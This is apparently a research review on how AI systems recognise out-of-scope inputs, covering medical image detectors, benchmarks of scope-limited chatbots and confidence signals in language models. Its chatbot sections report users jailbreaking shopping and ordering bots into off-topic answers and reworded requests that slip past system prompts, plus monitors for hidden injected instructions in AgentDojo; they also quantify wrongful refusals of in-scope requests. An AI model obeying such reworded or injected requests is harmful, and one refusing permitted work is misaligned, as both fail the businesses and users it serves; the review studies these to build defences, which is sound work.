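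Roy and colleagues also estimated the cost of mistakes. A wrong diagnosis cost 1, abstaining on a common condition cost 0.5, and abstaining on a rare one cost nothing. If $q$ is the chance that the condition is rare and $s$ is the chance that the best diagnosis is right if it isn't, answering is worthwhile only when

$$1-(1-q)\,s \le 0.5\,(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.2$, $s$ must be at least 0.75. When $q$ is above one third, the system should always abstain, however high its confidence in the best-fitting common condition.

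The five-model system had its lowest cost when it caught 92% of rare conditions, but this probably requires many false rejections. If the scores for common and rare conditions follow normal distributions with equal variance, a system with an AUROC of 0.83 would reject about half of the common conditions at that setting. Rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases, twice their share of the whole collection, so a clinic with the usual mixture should choose a more lenient threshold.

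### How much does pretraining help?

Large-scale pretraining greatly improved out-of-scope detection on everyday photographs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, as the in-scope data, and pictures from ten other classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, as the out-of-scope data. The best earlier AUROC on this near test was about 0.85.

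The researchers fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the 100 classes. It had already been trained on ImageNet-21k, a large photograph collection. The fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 0.96 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.92 with softmax confidence. The researchers also scored about 0.96 when they tried a slightly easier version of the task themselves.

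The type of network mattered too. A large convolutional network pretrained on the same data classified the 100 classes slightly more accurately than the basic transformer, but its AUROC was 0.90, compared with the transformer's 0.955. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that the exact type of pretraining also has a strong effect, and that some training recipes help with only one kind of unfamiliar image.

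This test may overstate how much pretraining would help with a class missing from the pretraining data. ImageNet-21k contains labelled pictures of cats and aeroplanes, so the transformer had probably learned to recognise the "unfamiliar" classes before the test. Rare skin diseases are much less likely to appear in a collection of everyday photographs. When Roy and colleagues replaced ordinary ImageNet pretraining with a far larger photograph collection, the AUROC with their loss rose only from 0.770 to 0.794. Pretraining on unlabelled skin images gave 0.788.

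A few out-of-scope examples can help more. Fort and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.987 with one labelled picture from each of the ten unfamiliar classes, and to 0.995 with ten from each. This method requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar classes will arrive.

### A new disease or a new scanner?

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detection methods on three medical classifiers. One identifies dividing cells in tissue images, one identifies the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain scans. The methods work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

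The benchmark has 14 datasets and separates three kinds of change. In the first, the labels stay the same, but the pictures come from another scanner or contain surgical smoke. Near out-of-scope pictures show, for example, other cancers, other instruments or strokes. Far out-of-scope pictures come from a different medical field or body part, such as heart scans sent to the brain classifier.

The table gives the AUROC of three methods on near out-of-scope pictures. ViM combines the classifier's raw scores with a measure of unusual features. The layer ensemble adds up Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network, using out-of-scope examples to set each layer's weight.

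| Method | Cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Layer ensemble | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |

Softmax confidence was little better than guessing, although it ranked requests very well for BERT in Rafe and Das's tests on CLINC150. For example, when the instrument classifier was given pictures of robotic instruments from operations on pigs, it labelled many of them "grasper" with an average probability of 94%, compared with only 79% for in-scope pictures with that label. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than everyday photographs and have fewer classes, which may favour methods that use features over those that use confidence.

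The layer ensemble's high score is misleading, as Gutbrod and colleagues warn. It detected cell images from a different scanner almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992, even though the cancer and the labels were the same. It did much worse on a different cancer when the images came from the original scanner and institution. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which depend heavily on the equipment. The system could therefore reject nearly every image after a hospital replaced its scanner, and might still miss a new disease.

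Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on how accurate the classifier is on images from the new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting such changes is useful because medical classifiers often generalise poorly. Their argument is reasonable until the hospital has checked the classifier's accuracy on the new images. If the classifier is still accurate, the hospital should add some of those images to its in-scope examples and set the threshold again.

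Text detectors can make a similar mistake, as Mahalanobis distance did with the paraphrased banking requests in the SCOPE tests. But a new scanner affects more inputs than a customer rewording a single request, because it changes every picture it takes.

Far pictures weren't always easy to detect either. On the surgery videos, ViM's AUROC fell from 0.811 for near pictures to 0.553 for far ones, which showed bowel polyps and cataract operations. The classifier labelled many polyp pictures "no instrument" more confidently than it labelled in-scope pictures. That label may be correct, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know about the polyp.

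Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, describe a newer method that does well without out-of-scope examples. It joins the features from early and late layers into one list and finds the 512 directions in which in-scope pictures vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared size of whatever lies outside them. Averaged over the three OpenMIBOOD tasks, with near and far pictures together, its AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.854 for the next best method without out-of-scope examples and 0.578 for softmax. It added less than 1% to the running time when the system processed at least 16 pictures at once. Because the method also uses early layers, part of its lead may come from recognising different equipment.

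Detectors can also miss a visible change because of its colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods on skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial images. They trained a skin classifier on pictures without pen marks, then tested detectors on pictures with them. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. People would probably expect the opposite, since black ink resembles the training pictures less.

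Anthony and colleagues explain that the classifier's features already vary a lot along the directions that represent colour. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to such directions, so a large change of colour adds little to the score. Removing those directions from the features reduced the problem for several methods. They also mention that recent US and EU regulatory guidance stresses handling unfamiliar inputs, so a manufacturer may have to test for these.

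### General vision-language models against small classifiers

A vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with written labels, without being trained on the task. The simplest way to detect an out-of-scope picture is to apply softmax to the similarities between the picture and the labels, and reject the picture if the top value is low.

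Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues found in *COOkeD* (2025) that CLIP was generally better at rejecting far pictures, while a classifier trained for the task could be strong on near ones. On pictures of textures, which are unlike most of what CLIP handles well, the small classifier ResNet-18 clearly beat CLIP at near detection. Averaging the probabilities from CLIP, a small classifier and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features gave more consistent results than using one of them alone.

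In medicine, recognising an unsuitable picture and diagnosing a suitable one are separate abilities. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general CLIP model detected everyday photographs with an AUROC of 0.99 but couldn't classify the medical images. FLAIR, a specialist model for eye images, classified them well, but its softmax score had an AUROC of only 0.54 for detecting eye diseases missing from its list of labels, 0.42 for images from a different type of eye camera and 0.76 for everyday photographs.

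More detailed labels, with descriptions of the anatomy and the signs of disease, raised FLAIR's three figures to 0.67, 0.88 and 0.82. For UniMedCLIP, which covers many kinds of medical image, such labels improved detection of missing diseases from 0.54 to 0.71 but reduced detection of everyday photographs from 0.63 to 0.35. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put all everyday photographs into one category with high confidence.

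*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, November 2026) allows a rough comparison with small classifiers on the same cell images. It combines features from several layers of a medical vision-language model with the picture's similarities to the written labels, then measures Mahalanobis distance from 1,815 unlabelled in-scope pictures. With UniMedCLIP, the method reached an AUROC of 0.875 on near pictures and 1.000 on far ones. The simple softmax score reached only 0.47 on the near pictures.

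CLASP's near AUROC of 0.875 is far above the 0.627 ViM achieved with a small classifier, but much of that difference may come from using several layers. CLASP's near and far results average 0.94, while the method of Krumpl and colleagues averaged 0.92 on the cell images with a small classifier. The two studies may not average their tests in the same way, so a gap this small is weak evidence that CLASP is better. The choice of vision-language model had a larger effect, since CLASP's near AUROC fell to 0.706 with another medical model, BioMedCLIP.

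Neither vision-language model was good at recognising new diseases on chest X-rays. Islam and colleagues treated normal lungs and pneumonia as in-scope. CLASP separated these X-rays from everyday photographs perfectly and from children's X-rays with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, but the AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66 for adult X-rays with other findings. It separated scans of healthy brains from scans of brains with tumours almost perfectly, but the two sets came from different collections, so differences in how the hospitals made the scans may have helped.

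## Can a general assistant be kept to one narrow job?

In late 2025, users persuaded a shopping chatbot on Gap's website to talk about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the start-up that supplies the software, apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor", according to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*. But when one of the article's reporters asked two other companies' chatbots off-topic questions, both answered. The chatbot at Glean, an AI search company, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people. The chatbot at AutoRabit, a company that helps developers manage software code, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose.

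In March 2026, developers reported that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, would also write Python code. One of them connected it to a coding program, as Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes, and Chipotle then blocked this use. The same month, a user posted an answer about robot sensors from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (2026) reports that the site also got Rufus to explain the differences between two families of computer processor, though most of its other attempts failed. A reader commented that comparing two types of product is just what a shopping assistant is for, so people may disagree about where an assistant's scope ends.

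CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treats the Chipotle case as a minor embarrassment whose main risk was the cost of computing the answers. It treats such failures as serious only when they involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives an example involving regulated advice. A user asks an assistant in clinical research software for a diagnosis, although the assistant is meant only to answer questions about the software. Its answer could break professional or regulatory rules even if it is medically correct.

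CX Foundation also lists an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount that was no longer available. The airline argued unsuccessfully in small claims court that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a question about discounts is in scope for an airline's chatbot, so keeping it on topic wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

### Why instructions are a weak boundary

A general model that takes burrito orders can still write Python, and its developers trained it to help with almost any request. A company restricts it to one job with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Lei and colleagues suggest that an out-of-scope request weakens the system prompt's influence because the request comes later, just before the model's reply.

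Training against harmful requests doesn't help with the question about vodka, which only Glean has a reason to refuse.

Many system prompts also describe what an assistant does without listing what falls outside its job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) notes that a prompt may identify an assistant as an HR helper or a travel planner and leave its limits implicit. The model then has to infer whether, for example, an HR helper should give legal advice about a dismissal.

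Companies can add a separate check outside the model. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said its abuse detection had stopped similar attempts against more than a dozen clients' chatbots but missed the one at Gap because the guardrails there were "inadvertently misconfigured". If that is right, the chatbot relied heavily on the separate check to stay in scope, since it answered once the check failed. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, advised in CX Foundation that companies enforce scope in the product as well as in the prompt.

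### Testing 21 assistants

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei and colleagues measured how well a detailed system prompt works on its own. They gave each model 21 jobs, including bank helper, medical scheduler and HR assistant. Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions per language, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. It also received 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects, and the same questions reworded to look in-scope.

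The score combines the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts, $A$, with the average of its refusal rates for plain and reworded exam questions, $R$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate on in-scope questions and the average refusal rate on out-of-scope ones, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. Mistral 24B, an open model, accepted 73.14% of in-scope questions. It refused 99.91% of the plain exam questions and 76.44% of the reworded ones, an average of 88.2%. Its score is 2 × 73.14 × 88.2 / (73.14 + 88.2), or 79.96.

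The table gives English results for some of the models.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain exam questions refused | Reworded questions refused | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
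| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

Two of the large closed models did very well, so on this test a system prompt can be enough to keep a strong model within its job. Most of the others refused plain exam questions but answered many of the reworded ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the opposite, and Lei and colleagues don't explain why.

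The score can favour a model that a company shouldn't choose. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests, of which 50 are out of scope, and 25 of those are reworded to look in-scope. At the rates in the table, Mistral 24B would wrongly refuse about 255 in-scope requests and answer 6 out-of-scope ones. Qwen-3 235B would wrongly refuse 9 and answer 18. Mistral has the higher score but would make almost ten times as many mistakes.

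### Do size and reasoning help?

Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. They tested the largest only without it. The English scores were as follows.

| Parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 30.8 | 12.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 17.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 78.7 |
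| 8 billion | 79.3 | 42.1 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 49.4 |
| 30 billion | 65.1 | 88.6 |
| 32 billion | 71.6 | 34.2 |
| 235 billion | 77.8 | not tested |

The two smallest models did badly, but scores did not improve steadily with size above 4 billion parameters. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 235-billion-parameter one. It refused 46% of the reworded questions, compared with 29% for the larger model, but it also refused 12% of in-scope questions, compared with 1%. The larger model would still be the better choice if most questions were in scope.

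Reasoning lowered the score in five of the seven comparisons. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more likely to find a justification for accepting a misleading request. That can't be true of every model, because reasoning raised the 30-billion-parameter model's refusal rate for reworded questions from 24% to 93%. With reasoning, that model had the highest score of any open model in the study, well above the 79.96 that the paper's abstract presents as the best. Differences in how Qwen's developers trained each version may matter more than reasoning itself.

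A model that has answered one out-of-scope question also becomes more likely to answer others in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues gave each of five models a reworded question that it tended to accept, then tested the model again. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for reworded questions and from almost 100% to 53% for plain ones. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 93% to 29%. A company could reduce this problem by checking each message without the earlier conversation, although some follow-up questions make no sense alone.

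This experiment used only the HR assistant, which was unusually strict. Before the slip, Llama refused 69% of reworded questions in that role, compared with an average of 4% across all 21 assistants. The same model can evidently be much easier to keep in scope in one job than in another, perhaps because of how the system prompt is worded.

### How realistic are the questions?

Exam questions are an odd substitute for what customers ask. Few people would send a bank's chat assistant a multiple-choice chemistry question, and the format alone suggests that it is unrelated to banking. The plain exam questions are therefore far out of scope, and a refusal rate above 95% on them is weak evidence of how a model would treat a mortgage question when its job is limited to cards.

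The reworded questions look more like in-scope ones, but they represent users who are trying to mislead the assistant. They are closer to requests from someone who wants free coding help from a burrito bot than to those from a confused customer. Exam questions also can't show whether an assistant obeys more specific limits in its system prompt, such as a ban on processing transactions.

Copty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested a newer model on requests closer to each assistant's job. They generated 35 assistants with different purposes, chosen so that the same action could be in-scope for one and out-of-scope for another. Their benchmark has 887 requests of four types:

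- in-scope requests
- out-of-scope requests with no bad intent
- deliberate attempts to use the assistant for something else
- attacks, such as attempts to extract data

With only its original system prompt, GPT-5.6-luna fully carried out 97% of the in-scope requests. It refused 85% of the deliberate attempts to repurpose the assistant but fully refused only 49% of the innocent out-of-scope ones, perhaps because nothing about the innocent requests looks suspicious.

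The 49% probably understates what the model could do with good instructions. Some system prompts deliberately omitted limits that appeared only in the company's policies, so the model couldn't enforce them. A partial refusal also counted as a failure. Results from real use could be better or worse, because language models wrote the requests and graded the replies, and the assistants' replies were simulated.

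### Reminder prompts

The easiest remedy is to add a line of text after each user message. Lei and colleagues tried a reminder to refer back to the system prompt before replying. The table shows the effect on seven models in English.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Reworded questions refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 98% | 4% → 85% |
| Qwen-3 30B, without reasoning | 85% → 86% | 24% → 97% |
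| Mistral 24B | 73% → 80% | 76% → 99% |
| Phi-4 15B | 95% → 84% | 28% → 80% |
| GPT-5 | 99% → 98% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% → 57% | 37% → 94% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% → 37% | 18% → 69% |

A one-sentence reminder raised Llama's score from 54 to 95, which suggests that the model could recognise many of these questions as out of scope but wasn't applying its instructions.

The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-scope questions, up from 3%. If all out-of-scope requests were of the reworded kind, they would have to make up more than about 42% of traffic before the reminder reduced this model's total mistakes. With the reminder, Gemma accepted half as many in-scope questions as before.

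A different addition asks the model to restate the user's request in its simplest form and then respond to that. It caused fewer wrong refusals in Gemini Flash-Lite, which still accepted 82% of in-scope questions and refused 71% of reworded out-of-scope questions. But it helped Llama much less, which refused only 37% of the reworded questions. Developers can't tell in advance which reminder will suit a model, so they need to measure both wrong refusals and wrong acceptances whenever the model changes.

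Lei and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states directly. They ran in-scope questions through a model twice, once with its normal system prompt and once with a prompt that reversed the rules. They then shifted the model's states while it replied, using the difference between the two sets of hidden states as the direction. For a bank helper built on Qwen-3 4B, this raised the refusal rate for reworded questions from 24% to 45% but lowered in-scope acceptance from 97% to 91%. For one built on Ministral 8B, the refusal rate rose only from 0% to 6%. The best layer to steer and the best strength also differed between models and jobs, so each new assistant would need its own search for them.

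### A separate filter

A filter checks each request before it reaches the assistant and blocks those that are off-topic. It can be much smaller than the assistant, and a user can't draw it into a long conversation. Like the hidden-state gates described earlier, it can stop a request before the assistant writes anything.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, trained such a filter for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers common questions about a cash management product. They had 250 real in-scope queries but no off-topic ones, so they had language models write 250. The process works in rounds:

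1. A generator model writes off-topic queries, using the real queries and a written definition of the topic.
2. A second model receives pairs of one real and one artificial query, guesses which is artificial, and explains its guess.
3. A third model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, so that the next queries are harder to distinguish from real ones.

Realism matters because all the in-scope training examples are real and all the off-topic ones are artificial, so a filter could learn to recognise artificial writing and ignore the topic. This may have happened when the researchers skipped the repeated rounds. Without them, the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for in-scope and off-topic queries) of 0.45, compared with 0.66 with the full process.

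GPT-5.2, a far larger model that was prompted rather than trained for the task, also had a macro F1 of 0.45. The test set contained 154 in-scope and 46 off-topic queries, all written by real users. Accepting every query would give a macro F1 of about 0.44 and an accuracy of 0.77, higher than the trained filter's 0.76 and GPT-5.2's 0.72.

The published figures make it possible to work out roughly what each model did.

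| Model | Off-topic queries caught (calculated) | In-scope queries wrongly blocked (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained filter | about 22 of 46 | about 24 of 154 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | about 2 of 46 | about 12 of 154 |
| Accept everything | 0 of 46 | 0 of 154 |

The trained filter was clearly better than GPT-5.2 at telling off-topic queries from legitimate ones. But it missed half of the off-topic queries and blocked about one in six legitimate ones, which would be hard to justify for a customer helpline.

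GPT-5.2's result is surprisingly poor compared with GPT-5's refusals of exam questions. One likely reason is that people using a cash management chatbot ask off-topic questions about related financial matters, and what counts as off-topic depends on JPMorgan's definition. The prompt may also have contributed. Another language model wrote it, to keep hand-tuning out of the comparison, whereas a developer would normally revise a prompt that caught 2 of 46 queries.

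A filter trained this way works for only one assistant and must be retrained if that assistant's scope changes. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes a more general filter, which receives the assistant's system prompt together with the user's request and judges whether they match. The researchers used GPT-4o to write more than 2 million such pairs, half on-topic and half off-topic. A company could then use the filter for a new assistant without collecting any requests first.

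The training pairs cover several languages and include both very short and long requests. The off-topic requests range up to completely unrelated ones, such as asking a healthcare policy assistant for a Python program. For an outside test, the researchers paired harmful requests and attempts to defeat safety rules with randomly chosen system prompts. Nearly all such requests are far from a narrow assistant's job. Good results would therefore be reassuring about the Chipotle problem but not about requests close to the assistant's job, which were at least part of the difficulty at JPMorgan.

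### Writing down the assistant's purpose

Copty and colleagues argue that a filter needs a better description of the assistant than its system prompt usually gives. They have a language model write a profile with five parts: the assistant's purpose, the tasks it may perform, how it may use its tools, which data it may use, and what it must refuse or pass on. The model draws on company policy, a description of the role and the assistant's technical configuration, which take priority in that order if they conflict.

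A classifier then sorts each request into one of the benchmark's four types. Copty and colleagues gave the same classifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, different information about the assistant. Its F1 for innocent out-of-scope requests was 2% with no information, 8% with the original policies and configuration, and 76% with the profile. The published change in recall implies that it caught roughly 4% of these requests with the original documents and 78% with the profile.

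The size of that jump is suspicious, because the profile contains only information from the same documents. When given the documents themselves, the classifier labelled most of the harmless out-of-scope requests as in-scope. It may have been labelling requests by whether they seemed dangerous, and a clearer explanation of the "out-of-scope" label might have produced some of the same gain.

The test may also favour the profiles, because another model, MAI-Thinking-1, both wrote them and checked whether each benchmark request fitted its label. The researchers discarded requests that it rejected, so the test was less likely to include requests whose intended label conflicted with the model's interpretation of an assistant's scope. People who reviewed 100 of the remaining requests agreed with 98% of the labels, so the labels seem sound, but the most ambiguous cases may be missing.

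The profile also helped when Copty and colleagues used it in two methods that change GPT-5.6-luna's input. One rewrites or blocks the request, and the other rewrites the system prompt. The researchers compared both with DataFilter, an existing method that removes suspicious instructions from the text.

| Method | In-scope requests fully carried out | Innocent out-of-scope requests fully refused |
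|---|---:|---:|
| Original system prompt only | 97% | 49% |
| DataFilter | 90% | 67% |
| Request rewritten or blocked using the profile | 91% | 85% |
| System prompt rewritten using the profile | 94% | 77% |

Rewriting the system prompt looks practical because it happens once and adds no extra model to each request, but much of its benefit may not come from the profile. Another method only varies how the prompt separates instructions from user text. It contains no information about scope, yet it raised the refusal rate for out-of-scope requests to 72%. The profile's advantage over this method was 5 percentage points.

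Rewriting or blocking the request had a larger effect, but it requires another model call for every message. Copty and colleagues expect that a smaller, faster model could check requests once the profile exists, but they haven't tested this. A company could combine their approach with the previous one by giving a small trained filter the profile instead of the system prompt.

### Training the model to refuse

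A company that can retrain its model can try to build the boundary into it. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compares several ways to limit a model's scope, including prompting, fine-tuning, learning from preferences between replies, and Circuit Breakers, on three model families. Circuit Breakers, first proposed for general safety, trains a model so that unwanted requests disrupt the hidden states it would need to answer them.

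Simple supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on in-scope requests paired with answers and irrelevant ones paired with refusals, worked best when the researchers had a diverse set of irrelevant requests. When the irrelevant requests lacked variety, the Circuit Breakers method did quite well. Small classifiers trained on out-of-scope examples also depend on variety.

Training also has practical disadvantages. A company needs access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and must retrain the assistant when its job grows. For example, a bank that starts selling insurance would have to retrain an assistant that had been trained to refuse all questions about insurance, whereas it could change a line in a system prompt in a minute.

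### When none of the tools fits

Many assistants now act through software tools. A banking assistant, for example, might have one tool that looks up a balance and another that makes a transfer. A request can then be out-of-scope because no tool can fulfil it. If a customer asks this assistant to raise a credit limit, it should say that it can't. Instead, it may mistakenly call the tool closest to the request, much as a classifier picks the nearest intent.

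*When2Call*, a 2025 benchmark from Nvidia researchers, tests this decision. The model receives a request and a list of tools, and must choose between calling a tool, asking the user for missing details and saying that the tools can't answer the request. If a customer wants to transfer money but hasn't named an amount, the model should ask for it, so a model that refuses whenever it meets a difficulty will also fail. The researchers found considerable room for improvement even in leading models. Training on comparisons between better and worse responses helped more than ordinary fine-tuning.

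A request can be out of scope even when the assistant has the tools to fulfill it. An HR assistant may have permission to search staff records, but helping a manager use them to plan a surprise party is outside its purpose. Permission checks won't catch this, because each action is allowed.

Copty and colleagues therefore also checked what an assistant had done after it finished. They used more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which assistants with tools encounter malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. A monitor given the assistant's profile separated runs in which the attack succeeded from other runs with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.897 for a monitor given the raw configuration. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares actions with the user's request, scored 0.909, but it raised far fewer false alarms at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where 96%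 of its alerts were correct, compared with 76% for the profile-based monitor.

AgentDojo assumes that the user's own request is legitimate, so these runs don't show how well either monitor would detect the surprise party request. AlignmentCheck would probably miss it, because the assistant would be doing what the user asked. A monitor with the profile has the information needed to flag the request, but it would do so only after the assistant had searched the records.

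## Do small and large models know which in-scope questions they will get wrong?

Language models of every size give some signal of which questions they will get wrong. The signal is usually weak when a model states its confidence, and stronger when it comes from comparing repeated answers or from a trained predictor. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but they aren't consistently better at declining the questions they would get wrong.

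Suppose a bank charges 0.4% on foreign transfers, with a minimum of €3, and a customer asks its assistant what sending €840 will cost. The question is in-scope, but a weak model may get the arithmetic wrong. A question about last night's match is out-of-scope, although the same model might answer it correctly. The bank decides what is in scope, so the scope stays the same whichever model it uses, but which questions are too hard for the model changes whenever the bank replaces or retrains it.

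A model can therefore be good at recognising out-of-scope questions but bad at predicting which in-scope ones it will get wrong. To recognise that the sports question is out of scope, a general model only has to compare it with the job description in its prompt. Predicting which sums it will get wrong is harder, because the prompt doesn't list them and the model's training text came mostly from people with different abilities. A small classifier can have the opposite problem, because its top probability may fall when it is likely to confuse two card intents but stay high for a request that matches neither.

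### Four confidence signals

Developers can get a confidence score for a language model's answer in four main ways:

- **Answer probability.** The software reads the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and takes their average or the lowest one. This costs almost nothing, but some commercial services don't supply the probabilities. Probability also gets divided between different wordings of the same answer.
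- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. This works with any model that returns text.
- **Agreement.** The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the score is the share of answers that match. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and computes $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share in group $k$. Ten matching answers give 0, and a split of eight, one and one gives 0.64.
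- **A trained predictor.** Developers mark a set of the model's answers as right or wrong, then train a small classifier (a probe) to predict the mark from the model's hidden states. It needs labelled answers but adds little time to each request.

The next table compares two of these signals on five invented answers.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Matching answers out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, right | 0.95 | 10 |
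| B, right | 0.90 | 9 |
| C, right | 0.95 | 7 |
| D, wrong | 0.95 | 8 |
| E, wrong | 0.90 | 4 |

AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Agreement correctly orders five of the six pairs of right and wrong answers, for an AUROC of 0.83. Stated confidence orders two correctly and ties on three, for an AUROC of 0.58. With agreement, the system could avoid mistakes by answering only A and B. With stated confidence, it can answer either all five or only the three at 0.95, one of which is wrong. Agreement is still an imperfect signal because a model can repeat the same mistake, as answer D shows.

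### Stated confidence in small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The version of TruthfulQA that Shen's software used always listed the right option first, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Otherwise, a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%.

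The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, even though accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Stated confidence was also poor at identifying mistakes. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, and the largest models reached only 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509.

Shen also proved that temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence, can't repair the worst cases. For a single stated confidence $c$ and a temperature $T$, it computes

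$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence by a temperature, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however high the temperature. For example, a confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by a temperature of 100 gives 0.022, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.505. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions. If a model with that accuracy always states a confidence above 0.5, its average confidence will remain at least 27.6 percentage points too high after scaling. The measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 28.3 points.

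Platt scaling adds a constant to the log-odds and can move confidences below 0.5. It cut Gemma3-1B's calibration error on the science questions from 68.7 points to 3.0. The corrected confidences were accurate on average, but the model's AUROC was still 0.516, so they were almost useless for choosing which answers to trust.

For each model and test, Shen then looked for a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence, using 200 calibration questions. Only three of the 22 model-test combinations had such a threshold.

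| Model and test | Error rate if it answers everything | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The first two already had error rates well below 20% without abstaining, so their certificates mostly reflect good answers. The confidence signal contributed much to the certificate only in the third, where the model had to decline more than half of the questions.

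No combination qualified at 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. Even with only one candidate threshold, certifying that limit would require at most 12 errors in 200 accepted answers, or 6%. The thresholds also didn't carry over between tests. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on science questions to TruthfulQA without correcting the confidences, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, two of them by about 30 points. A threshold that a bank sets on questions about fees may therefore not work for questions about mortgages.

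### Asking the question twice

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses a form of agreement that takes little compute. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with "I don't know" added as an option. If its choice changes in any way, the system abstains.

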